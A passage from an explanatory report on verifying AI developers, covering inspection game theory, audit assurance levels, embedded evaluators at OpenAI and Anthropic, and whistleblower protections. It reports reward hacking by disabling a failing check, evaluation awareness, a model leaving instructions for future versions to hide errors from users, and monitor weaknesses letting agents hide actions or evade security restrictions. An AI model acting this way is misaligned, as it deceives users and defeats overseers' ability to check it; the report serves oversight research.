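| 12 | Impossible | 71% |

A race between developers raises g, which moves them down the table. If a few extra weeks of undeclared training could decide who releases the leading model, g might rise from 1 to 6. The required inspection rate at d = 0.5 would then rise from 20% to 80%, but the race would not increase the inspectors' budget. Suppose they can afford to inspect 30% of training runs. That is more than enough when g is 1, but when g is 6 a developer that cheats can expect to gain 3.75, and the penalty would have to rise from 9 to 34 to deter it. A developer may also value cheating more if it suspects its rivals of cheating, so rumours alone can raise g.

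False alarms also weaken deterrence, because they reduce the advantage of being honest. Suppose 10% of inspections of honest developers wrongly end in the full penalty. At d = 0.5, the required inspection rate rises from 20% to 24% when g is 1, and from 80% to 91% when g is 6.

When the budget is too small to inspect everyone properly, inspectors also have to decide how to divide it. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* examines the case of two inspected parties, where the best division depends on whether extra effort brings increasing or diminishing returns. Suppose 50 days of work at a developer give a 10% chance of finding a violation, and 100 days give 60%. With 100 days in total, inspectors should choose one of the two developers at random and spend all their time there, since each then faces a 30% chance of detection instead of 10%. If 50 days gave a 40% chance,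 they should split the time equally.

### When inspecting pays

Inspectors have incentives as well. Suppose an inspection costs c, and detecting a violation is worth b to the inspectorate, for example because of the harm it prevents. If a fraction q of developers are cheating, an inspection brings in q × d × b on average. It is worth the cost only while:

q > c / (d × b)

With a cost of $200,000, a benefit of $10 million and d = 0.5, the limit is 4%. If inspections succeed in reducing cheating to fewer than one developer in 25, an inspectorate that judges each visit by its expected results will stop visiting. False alarms make it stop sooner. If 10% of inspections of honest developers produce a false alarm, and each false alarm costs the inspectorate $2 million in disputes, the limit rises to nearly 8%.

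When inspections stop, cheating becomes attractive again, and inspections resume once it spreads. In the model's equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour, developers cheat 4% of the time and inspectors visit just often enough to make cheating and honesty equally attractive. The 4% does not depend on the penalty L, so doubling L from 9 to 18 would not reduce cheating. It would cut the inspection rate from 20% to about 11% when g is 1.

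*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off in a system where one AI model checks another's answers: stronger penalties deter bad answers but reduce the incentive to audit. Its remedy is to keep adjusting the rewards for both models during training. Better tests help more than higher penalties. If d rises from 0.5 to 0.8, cheating in the example falls from 4% to 2.5%, and the inspection rate falls too. *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* (Wittman, 1989) lists it as one of the paradoxes of verification that inspectors use the technology less often as it improves.

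An inspectorate can escape the cycle by announcing an inspection rate and sticking to it, a strategy known as inspector leadership. In the example, if it commits to slightly more than 20%, honesty is the developer's best choice every time. The commitment has to be believable, because the inspectorate will be paying for visits on which it expects to find nothing. Weissenberger points out that an inspecting state that has achieved compliance would be tempted to accept everything from then on. In von Stengel's version with a fixed number of visits, the inspected party complies while visits remain and cheats once they run out.

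The temptation grows if inspectors are unsure what kind of state they are inspecting. Weissenberger distinguishes states that always violate, states that always comply and states that comply only because they might get caught. If the inspecting state is confident enough that its partner always complies, its best choice is not to verify at all. Years of clean inspections increase that confidence, although a state that complied only for fear of getting caught would have the same clean record.

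The IAEA's member states agree on how often to inspect and budget for those inspections, so Avenhaus and Krieger treat the number of visits as fixed. Inspectors then save nothing by skipping a visit, but they also can't easily add visits when a state's gain from cheating rises.

### How AI training breaks the assumptions

The simple game assumes that an inspection either finds a violation or does not. With AI training, the two sides may disagree about whether something counts as a violation, for example generating reinforcement-learning attempts during a declared pause. If the developer wins half of these arguments, d effectively falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The required inspection rate then doubles to 40% when g is 1, and no rate is high enough when g is 6. Agreeing on clear definitions in advance could therefore matter as much as better sensors.

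In the game, the developer also knows the penalty. The laws described earlier set maximum fines, but developers have little experience of how regulators will apply them, and a treaty might have no agreed penalty. If a developer thinks it has only a one-in-three chance of paying, L falls from 9 to 3 and the required rate at g = 1 rises from 20% to 50%, though nobody outside the company knows the actual value of g.

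Avenhaus and Krieger acknowledge that in many applications inspectors can estimate such values only roughly or not at all. Some decisions don't depend on them. If inspectors can visit the fuel store once, on any of three dates, their best plan is to choose the dates with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, whatever the operator stands to gain or lose. But whether that visit will deter the operator does depend on the gain and the penalty. Avenhaus and Krieger criticise IAEA administrators for trying to use one overall detection probability for states with different incentives, which the statistician Carl Bennett described as looking for "a technical solution of a political problem".

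Finally, sampling theory works best with many similar items, and there are few frontier training sites. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, large training runs will probably take place in a few large data centres unless an agreement prohibits them. With so few sites, inspectors would have trouble even measuring their false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 5%, there would be about a one-in-five chance that 30 inspections of honest developers would produce no false alarms.

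Inspectors could instead visit every declared site, which would raise p to 100%. With a penalty of 9, they would then need a detection probability of only 10% when g is 1 and 40% when g is 6. More visits would help only if they revealed something new, so deterrence would depend mainly on how much the developer let the inspectors see.

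## What do auditors inside AI companies get to see?

Contracts between developers and auditors set how much an auditor may see. Until the middle of 2026, these contracts mostly let outsiders test a model shortly before its release. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. For GPT-5, the tests covered whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive people and evade oversight, plan laboratory experiments, and attack computer systems. Some evaluators get more than 20 working days to test a model before its release, some get less than a week, and some get no access until the model is public.

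An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months and can look at how staff trained a model and what they did when something went wrong. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators on roughly the same terms as employees. OpenAI's first contracts offer much less than that, but they give evaluators access to records that outside testers have rarely seen.

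### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) according to how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the conclusion can cover | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly the properties of one system | Best current practice; proposed starting point for all frontier AI |
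| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well | Proposed near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions again | All relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Evidence that would hold up against a company that lies | The same, with significant deception ruled out | Not yet feasible |

If a developer claims that its model scored 12% on a danger test before release, an AAL-1 auditor might repeat the test and accept the company's word about which checkpoint it had used. An AAL-2 auditor might also read the original test logs and the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. An AAL-4 auditor would have to rule out forged logs and a second, worse result that went unrecorded. That would require something like the committed transcripts and chip accounting described earlier, which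 nobody has used on a frontier training run.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have more access at higher levels of assurance. This can include access to the model's internals, the training process, records of management decisions, interviews with staff, and the allocation of computing power. A record of which jobs ran on which chips can reveal a training run or a test that nobody mentioned. To protect secrets, the company might show the most sensitive material to only a few of the auditors, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI systems could also summarise material that is too sensitive to hand over.

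Brundage and colleagues warn that audit conclusions can also become misleading within days or weeks, because developers constantly change their models and the software around them. They want every conclusion to come with a list of its assumptions and to lapse automatically when any of them stops being true.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has published AEF-1, a standard on the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work. An evaluator can use it to report the terms it accepted, so that readers know what limited its access to the evidence. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will do this for its work at OpenAI. Transluce's head of governance also chairs the Forum, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), so the standard comes from the people who will report against it. This overlap is common in a young profession, and it matters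 less for a disclosure standard than it would for a standard with a pass mark.

### Why auditors want the training records

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers' intentions, argues that outsiders should assess the training run as well as the finished model. One of its reasons is evaluation awareness. A model may recognise that someone is testing it and behave more safely than in ordinary use. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of both deception and evaluation awareness could look harmless in every test and act differently after release. Evaluators would then need deeper access, including to the model's internals.

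Training records can help because they show which behaviour earned a reward. Suppose a developer trains a model on programming tasks, and a program scores each attempt by running a set of checks. In a few attempts, the model disables a check it would have failed and gets full marks. The final checkpoint may never do this in front of an evaluator, but the saved attempts contain both the trick and the reward for it. If the trick appears in 0.1% of attempts, an evaluator has to read about 3,000 attempts to be fairly sure of seeing it, according to the sampling formula in the previous section.

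In a more troubling case, reported in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun during training to leave instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. OpenAI published this finding itself. An outsider with only the released model might have found no trace of the instructions, and could not have said when they began.

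Apollo concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than any outsider could learn. But it argues that spotting a scheming model takes different skills from building one, and that a specialist could develop those skills and use them at several companies. A specialist could also read sensitive records and publish only the conclusion, which a developer cannot credibly do for itself. Apollo adds that this works only if such assessments become normal, because one cooperative developer cannot support the specialists alone. Apollo does this kind of work and would gain from the demand, but its argument about training records holds regardless, because a test of the final checkpoint leaves out everything that happened earlier in training.

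Access to the records does not settle a claim by itself. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), published soon after the September promises, makes this point in its title and discusses how to ensure that evaluation results are useful. An evaluator who can open a million saved attempts learns nothing from them until someone reads a suitable sample. If the developer chose the million from a larger collection, even a perfect reading supports conclusions only about the chosen attempts.

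Test results have a similar problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to draw conclusions from results about settings other than the one tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that several interacting models have many more sources of variation than a single model. An embedded evaluator can watch a model in more settings, including everyday use by staff, which probably helps more with the difficulty of generalizing to other settings than with the variation that interacting models add.

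### Six days on site

METR, a California nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, has the longest record of working with the developers. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 12 assessments done in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic between March 2023 and September 2026. It also lists three that METR did without any company's involvement, all on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR accepts no payment for these assessments, though companies have given it free access to models. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Risk Report covering four companies.

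The work after the July attack on Hugging Face was different because the main question was what had already happened. OpenAI let in two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They had only two days on site at first, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

Three people could not have read all the material in six days. According to METR's August 2026 report, OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If three people each read one a minute for eight hours a day, they would get through 8,640 in six days, or about an eighth. The investigators therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers. Greenblatt later wrote that these agents' output was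 often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, or left out key details.

This affects some findings more than others. A person could check any incriminating message that an AI agent pointed to, but if an agent found nothing in a batch of files, nobody was likely to read that batch again. The investigation is therefore better evidence for what it reported than for the absence of anything else. Greenblatt also admitted that researchers lack good ways to understand what many AI agents are doing when they work together, and more days on site would not have solved that.

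### The September promises

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. In it he promised to have independent evaluators working inside Anthropic. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said his company would do the same and spoke of "employee-like access". Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed the idea but cautioned that a handful of organisations should not control the oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

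Google and Meta made a weaker promise that month when they signed the White House Accord, which does not require the outside auditor to be based in the company's offices.

Six days after the essay, Anthropic explained its plan in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). It says the evaluators will have access "comparable to an employee's" and will be able to observe models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and releases them, and talk to staff. Anthropic expects the evaluators to check whether it keeps its safety commitments, and says they can report incidents. This access would let them examine claims about conduct that training records cannot settle, such as whether managers stopped a run after an incident and what they knew at the time.

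However, an employee's access is a vague measure because it depends on the job. Finance staff cannot normally read the training code, and engineers who can read it may never see board minutes. In October METR offered a more exact version. Mother Jones reports that METR wants outside researchers to have the access to code and computing systems that an employee studying similar questions would typically have, including the training code and the simulated environments in which the company trains and tests its models. Under that definition, an evaluator who studies deception in reinforcement learning should see what OpenAI's own specialists see, but not necessarily unrelated material such as payroll records.

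### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consulting company Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes testing the safeguards on Anthropic's models, trying to make the models misbehave, and assessing their *alignment*, meaning whether they do what their developer intends. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years.

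The funding comes to $200 million a year from each of the two companies, which is a lot by the standards of AI evaluation. At an assumed cost of $500,000 per person, either company's share would pay for 400 evaluators, whereas nonprofit evaluators send teams of two to six. Reading a large part of the training records, rather than just a sample, would still require an organisation of Accenture's size or much better AI agents.

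The objection is that Accenture has other reasons to keep Anthropic happy, because it earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI and is Anthropic's business partner in that work. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter about what makes an embedded evaluator independent. They wrote that, at a minimum, a frontier AI company should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings.

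Anthropic does not own Accenture, and there is no sign that Accenture's fee depends on what it finds. The condition about other business is more of a problem, because a consultancy that hopes for more work from a client can tell which findings would be unwelcome, even if its contract doesn't penalize them. Anthropic is also paying for the evaluation directly. It says it is doing this because the work is urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

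Anthropic's agreement with Accenture is not exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes a promise of more evaluators within weeks. Accenture will also work for other developers, which could make it less dependent on Anthropic. In September, Anthropic was talking to METR about having it do parts of the evaluation with its own funding.

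David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Most people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them have worked with, studied with or been funded by people at the developers, so a rule against every personal tie would leave very few auditors. Commercial ties are easier to avoid, as METR has shown by working without a fee.

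### Who decides what to publish

In an earlier exercise, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to try out an embedded arrangement by testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October the public learned how much control OpenAI had kept. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff. OpenAI's people accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

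The auditors found several new weaknesses. One could have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions from the monitor, and another might have let OpenAI's coding agents get around security restrictions. An outsider with only the finished model would probably have missed them. The exercise is the best evidence so far that embedded access can reveal things that ordinary testing cannot.

METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report and the public a broad summary. They had agreed to this in advance and given OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not say independently what OpenAI had removed. Readers of the summary therefore cannot tell whether the missing material is harmless technical detail or something that would change their overall assessment. METR and Redwood said they expect more openness in future evaluations.

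Some of the secrecy is justified. Nobody should publish instructions for evading a monitoring system that is still in use, and CNA says AI companies also fear that evaluators might carry secrets to their rivals. These are good reasons to remove technical details, but they don't explain why the evaluators could not disclose that they had removed something, or how much the removal mattered.

OpenAI says it has since repaired every weakness that affected safeguards in actual operation, but METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs. The findings also describe the monitoring system as it was on 21 July or earlier, and OpenAI had expanded it by the time the summary appeared on 22 October. They show that the system had these holes in July, but give little indication of how many it had in October. Brundage and colleagues would mark such a conclusion with an expiry condition.

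### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors": Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, an interpretability research company. All four will look at whether models behave as intended during training and internal use, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect unintended behaviour.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), reproduces much of what OpenAI and Apollo have said about the terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any single agreement. A dash in the table marks a term that neither these sources nor the press reports specify.

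| Term | Apollo | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months, with six people | — | Six weeks from early December | — |
| Models and records | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, code, training data, attempts and rewards, monitoring records | Checkpoints, attempts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; selected tests; records of earlier runs; safety documents | The inside of models during training |
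| People OpenAI approves | The employees Apollo may speak to | — | Transluce's team, and the researchers it meets | — |
| Payment | — | METR accepts none | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | — |
| Redaction | OpenAI may request it for confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable | — | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information | — |
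| Publication | Two reports | — | One report, on released models only | Some findings, as the work goes on |
| Appeal | — | — | OpenAI's contact person, then its executives and a board committee | — |

Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control, that even strong tests do not provoke them to try, that they have not tried during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. To assess the first claim, Apollo can read task attempts from reinforcement learning, along with the rewards they earned and any reasoning the model wrote down. It can also question checkpoints from the middle of training. This is close to the assessment of training runs that Apollo has argued for.

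The third claim is about completeness, because it says that something never happened. UA.News reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, specific models and specific periods. Apollo could therefore support the statement that those models made no attempt during those periods, as far as the records show. The strength of that support depends on the fourth claim, because clean records are weak evidence if a model can plan an attempt without leaving any sign in its written reasoning or actions.

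OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad. Apollo will have trouble checking that OpenAI keeps this promise, because it would need to know what a document contained to judge why OpenAI withheld it.

A further rule lets Apollo publish what an employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentions that the company ran a test four times and reported the best result, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or the logs of all four runs to publish this. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstanding, but it also gives the company a say over whether Apollo can publish facts that exist only in people's memories. Apollo can still report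 that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far and look for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors missed. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and change its methods as it learns more. This freedom is valuable because an auditor that has to agree to a list of tests in advance can only look where it already expected problems. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in outline on another test of the monitoring system, which might show whether the summer's repairs worked.

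OpenAI selected the run, though. Choosing the largest run is sensible because it leaves OpenAI little choice, provided METR can confirm that it was the largest. METR would need records of how OpenAI allocates its computing power, which OpenAI does not mention in its description of METR's access. A smaller run could also have had worse problems. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the assessment is less extensive than the one METR proposed in October, which aimed to work out the worst plausible outcomes from a developer's AI agents.

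Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. This comes closest to an ordinary audit, because it assesses the quality of the company's own checks. Transluce will see the raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while it works towards an answer, and can also run some of its own tests. It may ask for more access during the review, and OpenAI will decide on each request. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

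Transluce says its access is not "employee-level" or "employee-like". It is not allowed to publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will work with at least one. This is a serious gap, because a developer's most capable model is often one it has not released, and outsiders have no other way to test it. The public report would have to omit even the most serious finding about such a model. The unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company's safety work. Transluce can also take disputes directly to that committee. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers but belongs to the same organisation, so no outsider makes the final decision.

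Goodfire will use its software to look inside models while OpenAI trains them, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and help to correct it. ITPro notes that the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make the models safer, but it would be a mistake to count it as an independent check, because a company that helps to repair a training run has some interest in concluding that the repair worked.

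The pilots with Apollo, METR and Transluce seem to fall between assurance levels AAL-1 and AAL-2. The evaluators see much more non-public material than earlier testers did, and can examine checkpoints and saved attempts without depending on OpenAI's summaries. But each pilot covers a narrow subject rather than the whole company, and none of the four is meant to check how much computation OpenAI used or whether its public summary of training data is complete. A regulator or rival that wanted to verify OpenAI's claims about either would get little help from the pilots as they stand.

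Auditors are getting much more time. Three investigators with six days on site had a combined total of at most 18 working days, while six people from Apollo will have roughly 500 over four months. Transluce has six weeks, including the end-of-year holidays, which is short for reviewing both the tests and many records. Transluce calls the pilot a first step.

### "Employee-like" or not?

Critics judged the announcement by what Altman had promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says the assessors have very narrow access. She says only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, who can point out what an outsider has missed. None of them can read Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's staff use, so they have less access than an ordinary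 employee.

Slack messages show what people at a company knew and when they began to worry, which formal records of decisions tend not to show. To check a statement such as "we stopped the run as soon as we noticed the problem", an auditor would want the messages from the hours before the stop. But Slack is also full of personal matters, legal advice and unrelated plans, so a company has reasons to refuse unlimited access. It could instead let an evaluator search one team's messages from a specified week.

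Mother Jones argues that in a truly independent investigation, OpenAI would not have the final say on much of what the investigators examine, or set different terms for each of them. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but its objection to differing terms is fair. If Apollo can interview staff and another assessor cannot, their reports will differ for reasons unrelated to the models. A company with several evaluators could also give each of them a subject on which the company expects to do well. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this in November, when it asked METR to look for failures that OpenAI's own monitors had missed.

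OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. In a statement to NPR, carried by Boise State Public Radio, the company said it expects to deepen these relationships over time and share what it learns. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can request official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company is giving access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

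The first part of the reply is largely true. Anthropic also noted in September that nobody had settled what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. But by November evaluators had made proposals, including AEF-1, the assurance levels and METR's October documents. The lack of an agreed standard explains why the four contracts differ, but not why all of them are narrower than what Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised two months earlier. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord, which asks for less than Altman's pledge, and did not mention the pledge. He thinks the company may be backing away from it, but he welcomes the pilots, which no law required, and considers the four assessors well chosen.

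Some evidence supports the claim that access will deepen. In the summer, METR and Redwood could not disclose OpenAI's redactions, but by November Apollo and Transluce had both secured the right to say when redactions affected their conclusions. OpenAI and Transluce also intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, though they have not settled the details. Anthropic has promised more than OpenAI, but to an evaluator with closer commercial ties, and it said in September that it was still working out many of the details. Transluce's list of the requests OpenAI granted and refused should give outsiders their first direct measure of how much access an evaluator can get by asking.

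## Can employees reveal what inspectors miss?

An evaluator can ask for a record only if it suspects that the record exists, and the people most likely to know are the developer's own staff. In the hypothetical declaration from the first section, the developer left out one dataset, and a verifier might find no sign of it in the files or power readings. But someone downloaded and cleaned that dataset, and an engineer typed its name into a settings file. If the developer had secretly continued training during its two-week pause, the engineers who kept the run going would have known too.

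Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could help with every part of verification, including the search for hidden data centres, but it is unclear how well these methods work. Whistleblowing depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well the participants lie.

A good tip also makes other checks much faster. If the developer falsified eight of the 833 segments in the example run, a verifier choosing at random would need about seven months of replays for a 95% chance of finding one. If an employee said that all eight fell on a particular day, the verifier would have only 24 segments to choose from. Seven replays, taking about six days, would then be enough.

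### Interviews, reports and public statements

Because the verifier starts the conversation, confidential interviews can reach people who would never send in a complaint but would answer a direct question honestly. Interviewing many people chosen at random also makes it harder for the employer to work out who said what. However, the verifier still has to ask the right questions.

Under protected reporting, an employee reports to a regulator, and the law forbids the employer from punishing them for it. The regulator can keep the employee's name secret and use its powers to demand the documents the employee describes. But the public may never hear about the report, and the employee has to trust the regulator to act on it.

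Public disclosure, through a newspaper or an open letter, is harder for a company or a regulator to suppress. It can also reveal trade secrets or dangerous technical details, and it often exposes the person speaking. For agreements between states, Baker and colleagues have in mind narrowly scoped reports that are not made public.

### Who uncovers corporate fraud?

The best-known evidence on whistleblowers comes from company fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed in the United States between 1996 and 2004. They kept suits against American companies with at least $750 million in assets and removed weak cases, such as those dismissed by courts or settled for less than $3 million. For each of the remaining 216 cases, they searched the press, finding about 800 articles per case, and identified who had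 first brought the alleged fraud to light. They credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with exposing the energy company Enron, rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the press usually calls the whistleblower, because the scandal was already coming out when her information appeared.

In the study by Dyck and colleagues, employees revealed 17% of the frauds, as many as auditors (10%) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (7%), combined. The media and industry regulators revealed 13% each. The true share for employees may be higher, because some of the others may have been secretly tipped off by employees. Dyck and colleagues explain the result partly by the fact that employees come across evidence of fraud in their ordinary work, while an outside regulator has to search for it.

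Money seems to matter as well. Under the False Claims Act, people who report fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers. Such rewards are more likely in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries, and the difference remained when Dyck and colleagues controlled for other industry characteristics. Healthcare fraud may still be easier for staff to recognise, since a nurse knows whether a patient had the operation on the invoice.

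Successful claimants in the sample collected an average of $46.7 million, but most whistleblowers had no prospect of such a payment. In 45% of the cases that employees revealed, the employee did not come forward by name. In 82% of the cases where the employee was named, the employee alleged being fired, pushed out or given significantly different work, though some employers would dispute this.

Legal protection had less visible effect than money. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the employee protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 changed how many employees came forward, although the data cover only about two years under the Act. Over the same period, the share of frauds that auditors revealed rose from 6% to 24%, after a new standard gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud.

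In 2010, Congress created an SEC programme that pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected in cases where the penalties exceed $1 million. The fraud sample ends in 2004, so it supports the SEC programme only by analogy.

Rewards may attract false reports. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), in an earlier version of the same study, found that rewards for reporting fraud against the government aided detection without increasing frivolous lawsuits. But a lawsuit takes time and usually a lawyer, while anyone can submit a tip by filling in a form. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, and more than 14,000 of them came from two people. Those tips were not necessarily false, but the SEC still had to deal with them. A verifier of AI training would have one advantage, because it could check a tip that names a date and a cluster against chip logs and checkpoints.

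### OpenAI dismisses three researchers

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak worked on safety and the other two on alignment. Korbak had also been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI told AFP that the three employees it fired had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, says the company accused them of passing material to an outside AI safety organisation. Neither the material nor the organisation's name is public.

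Korbak and Balesni link their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He says he got no details and nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He suspects a further motive, because he had spent months warning that "we're losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think". Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, a letter from all three dismissed researchers to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before he shared anything.

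OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it does not dismiss people for doing so. It said it forgives good-faith mistakes, but that its investigation had found an unspecified breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter".

Outsiders cannot settle this dispute because OpenAI has published none of its evidence and the researchers may not know everything the investigation found. The two accounts may also conflict less than they appear to. If a researcher gave an evaluator a document without the right permission, OpenAI could call it mishandling even if the researcher saw it as cooperation. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. The new agreement with METR that OpenAI announced in November counts against that fear, though Korbak thinks the company is retreating from its promise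 of "employee-like access".

The dismissals could discourage other staff from speaking, whoever is right in the dispute. An employee who doesn't know which conversation broke the rules can't tell which conversations are safe. CNBC (2026) reported that Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to evaluators. This account is second-hand and comes from a person in dispute with the company. OpenAI says that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations.

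### The interview rules in the November pilots

OpenAI said in November that its assessors would talk to "the researchers and engineers responsible for the work", according to ITPro. Apollo's agreement gives the most detail on these interviews. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, and UA.News reports that Apollo can suggest candidates. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio.

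This rule reduces the number of people who might reveal unrelated secrets. Since the October dismissals, it may also reassure the people on the list, who know that OpenAI has authorised them to talk. But it seriously hinders everyone else, because an employee who wanted to tell Apollo about an undeclared training run would first have to tell OpenAI that they wanted to talk. Managers could also leave likely critics off the list, and Apollo would struggle to notice because it may not know who worked on what.

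Keeping the assessors out of Slack protects private conversations, but it also denies them the easiest way to find out who was involved in a decision. Old messages have another advantage over interviews, which is that employees wrote them before knowing an assessor might read them, so nobody has to decide to speak up.

Apollo needs OpenAI's attestation or independent evidence before it can publish what an employee says. But it can follow up on what it hears, so a casual remark might lead it to a log that it can cite.

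But asking for an attestation can expose the source. If only three people on the approved list knew that OpenAI had run a test four times, Apollo's request to confirm it would give OpenAI a short list of suspects. Apollo can say publicly when OpenAI declines, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls its right to explain such limits an essential part of the pilot. Readers still would not know whether OpenAI declined because the statement was false, secret or embarrassing. Apollo could make refusals more informative by publishing how many statements it submitted, because one refusal in 40 would look very different from 20 in 40.

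### What the law protects

Several laws now protect people who report problems at AI developers, but they differ in whom they protect and who may receive the report.

| Law | Whom it protects | Reports it covers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53, reported to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people in the company | Contractors and most other staff |
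| California's general labour code | All employees | Suspected breaches of the law, reported to public bodies or superiors | Broken promises that no law covers |
| New York's general labour law | Employees, former employees and independent contractors | Suspected breaches of the law and dangers to public health or safety, reported to superiors or public bodies | Staff must usually try to tell the employer before going to a public body |
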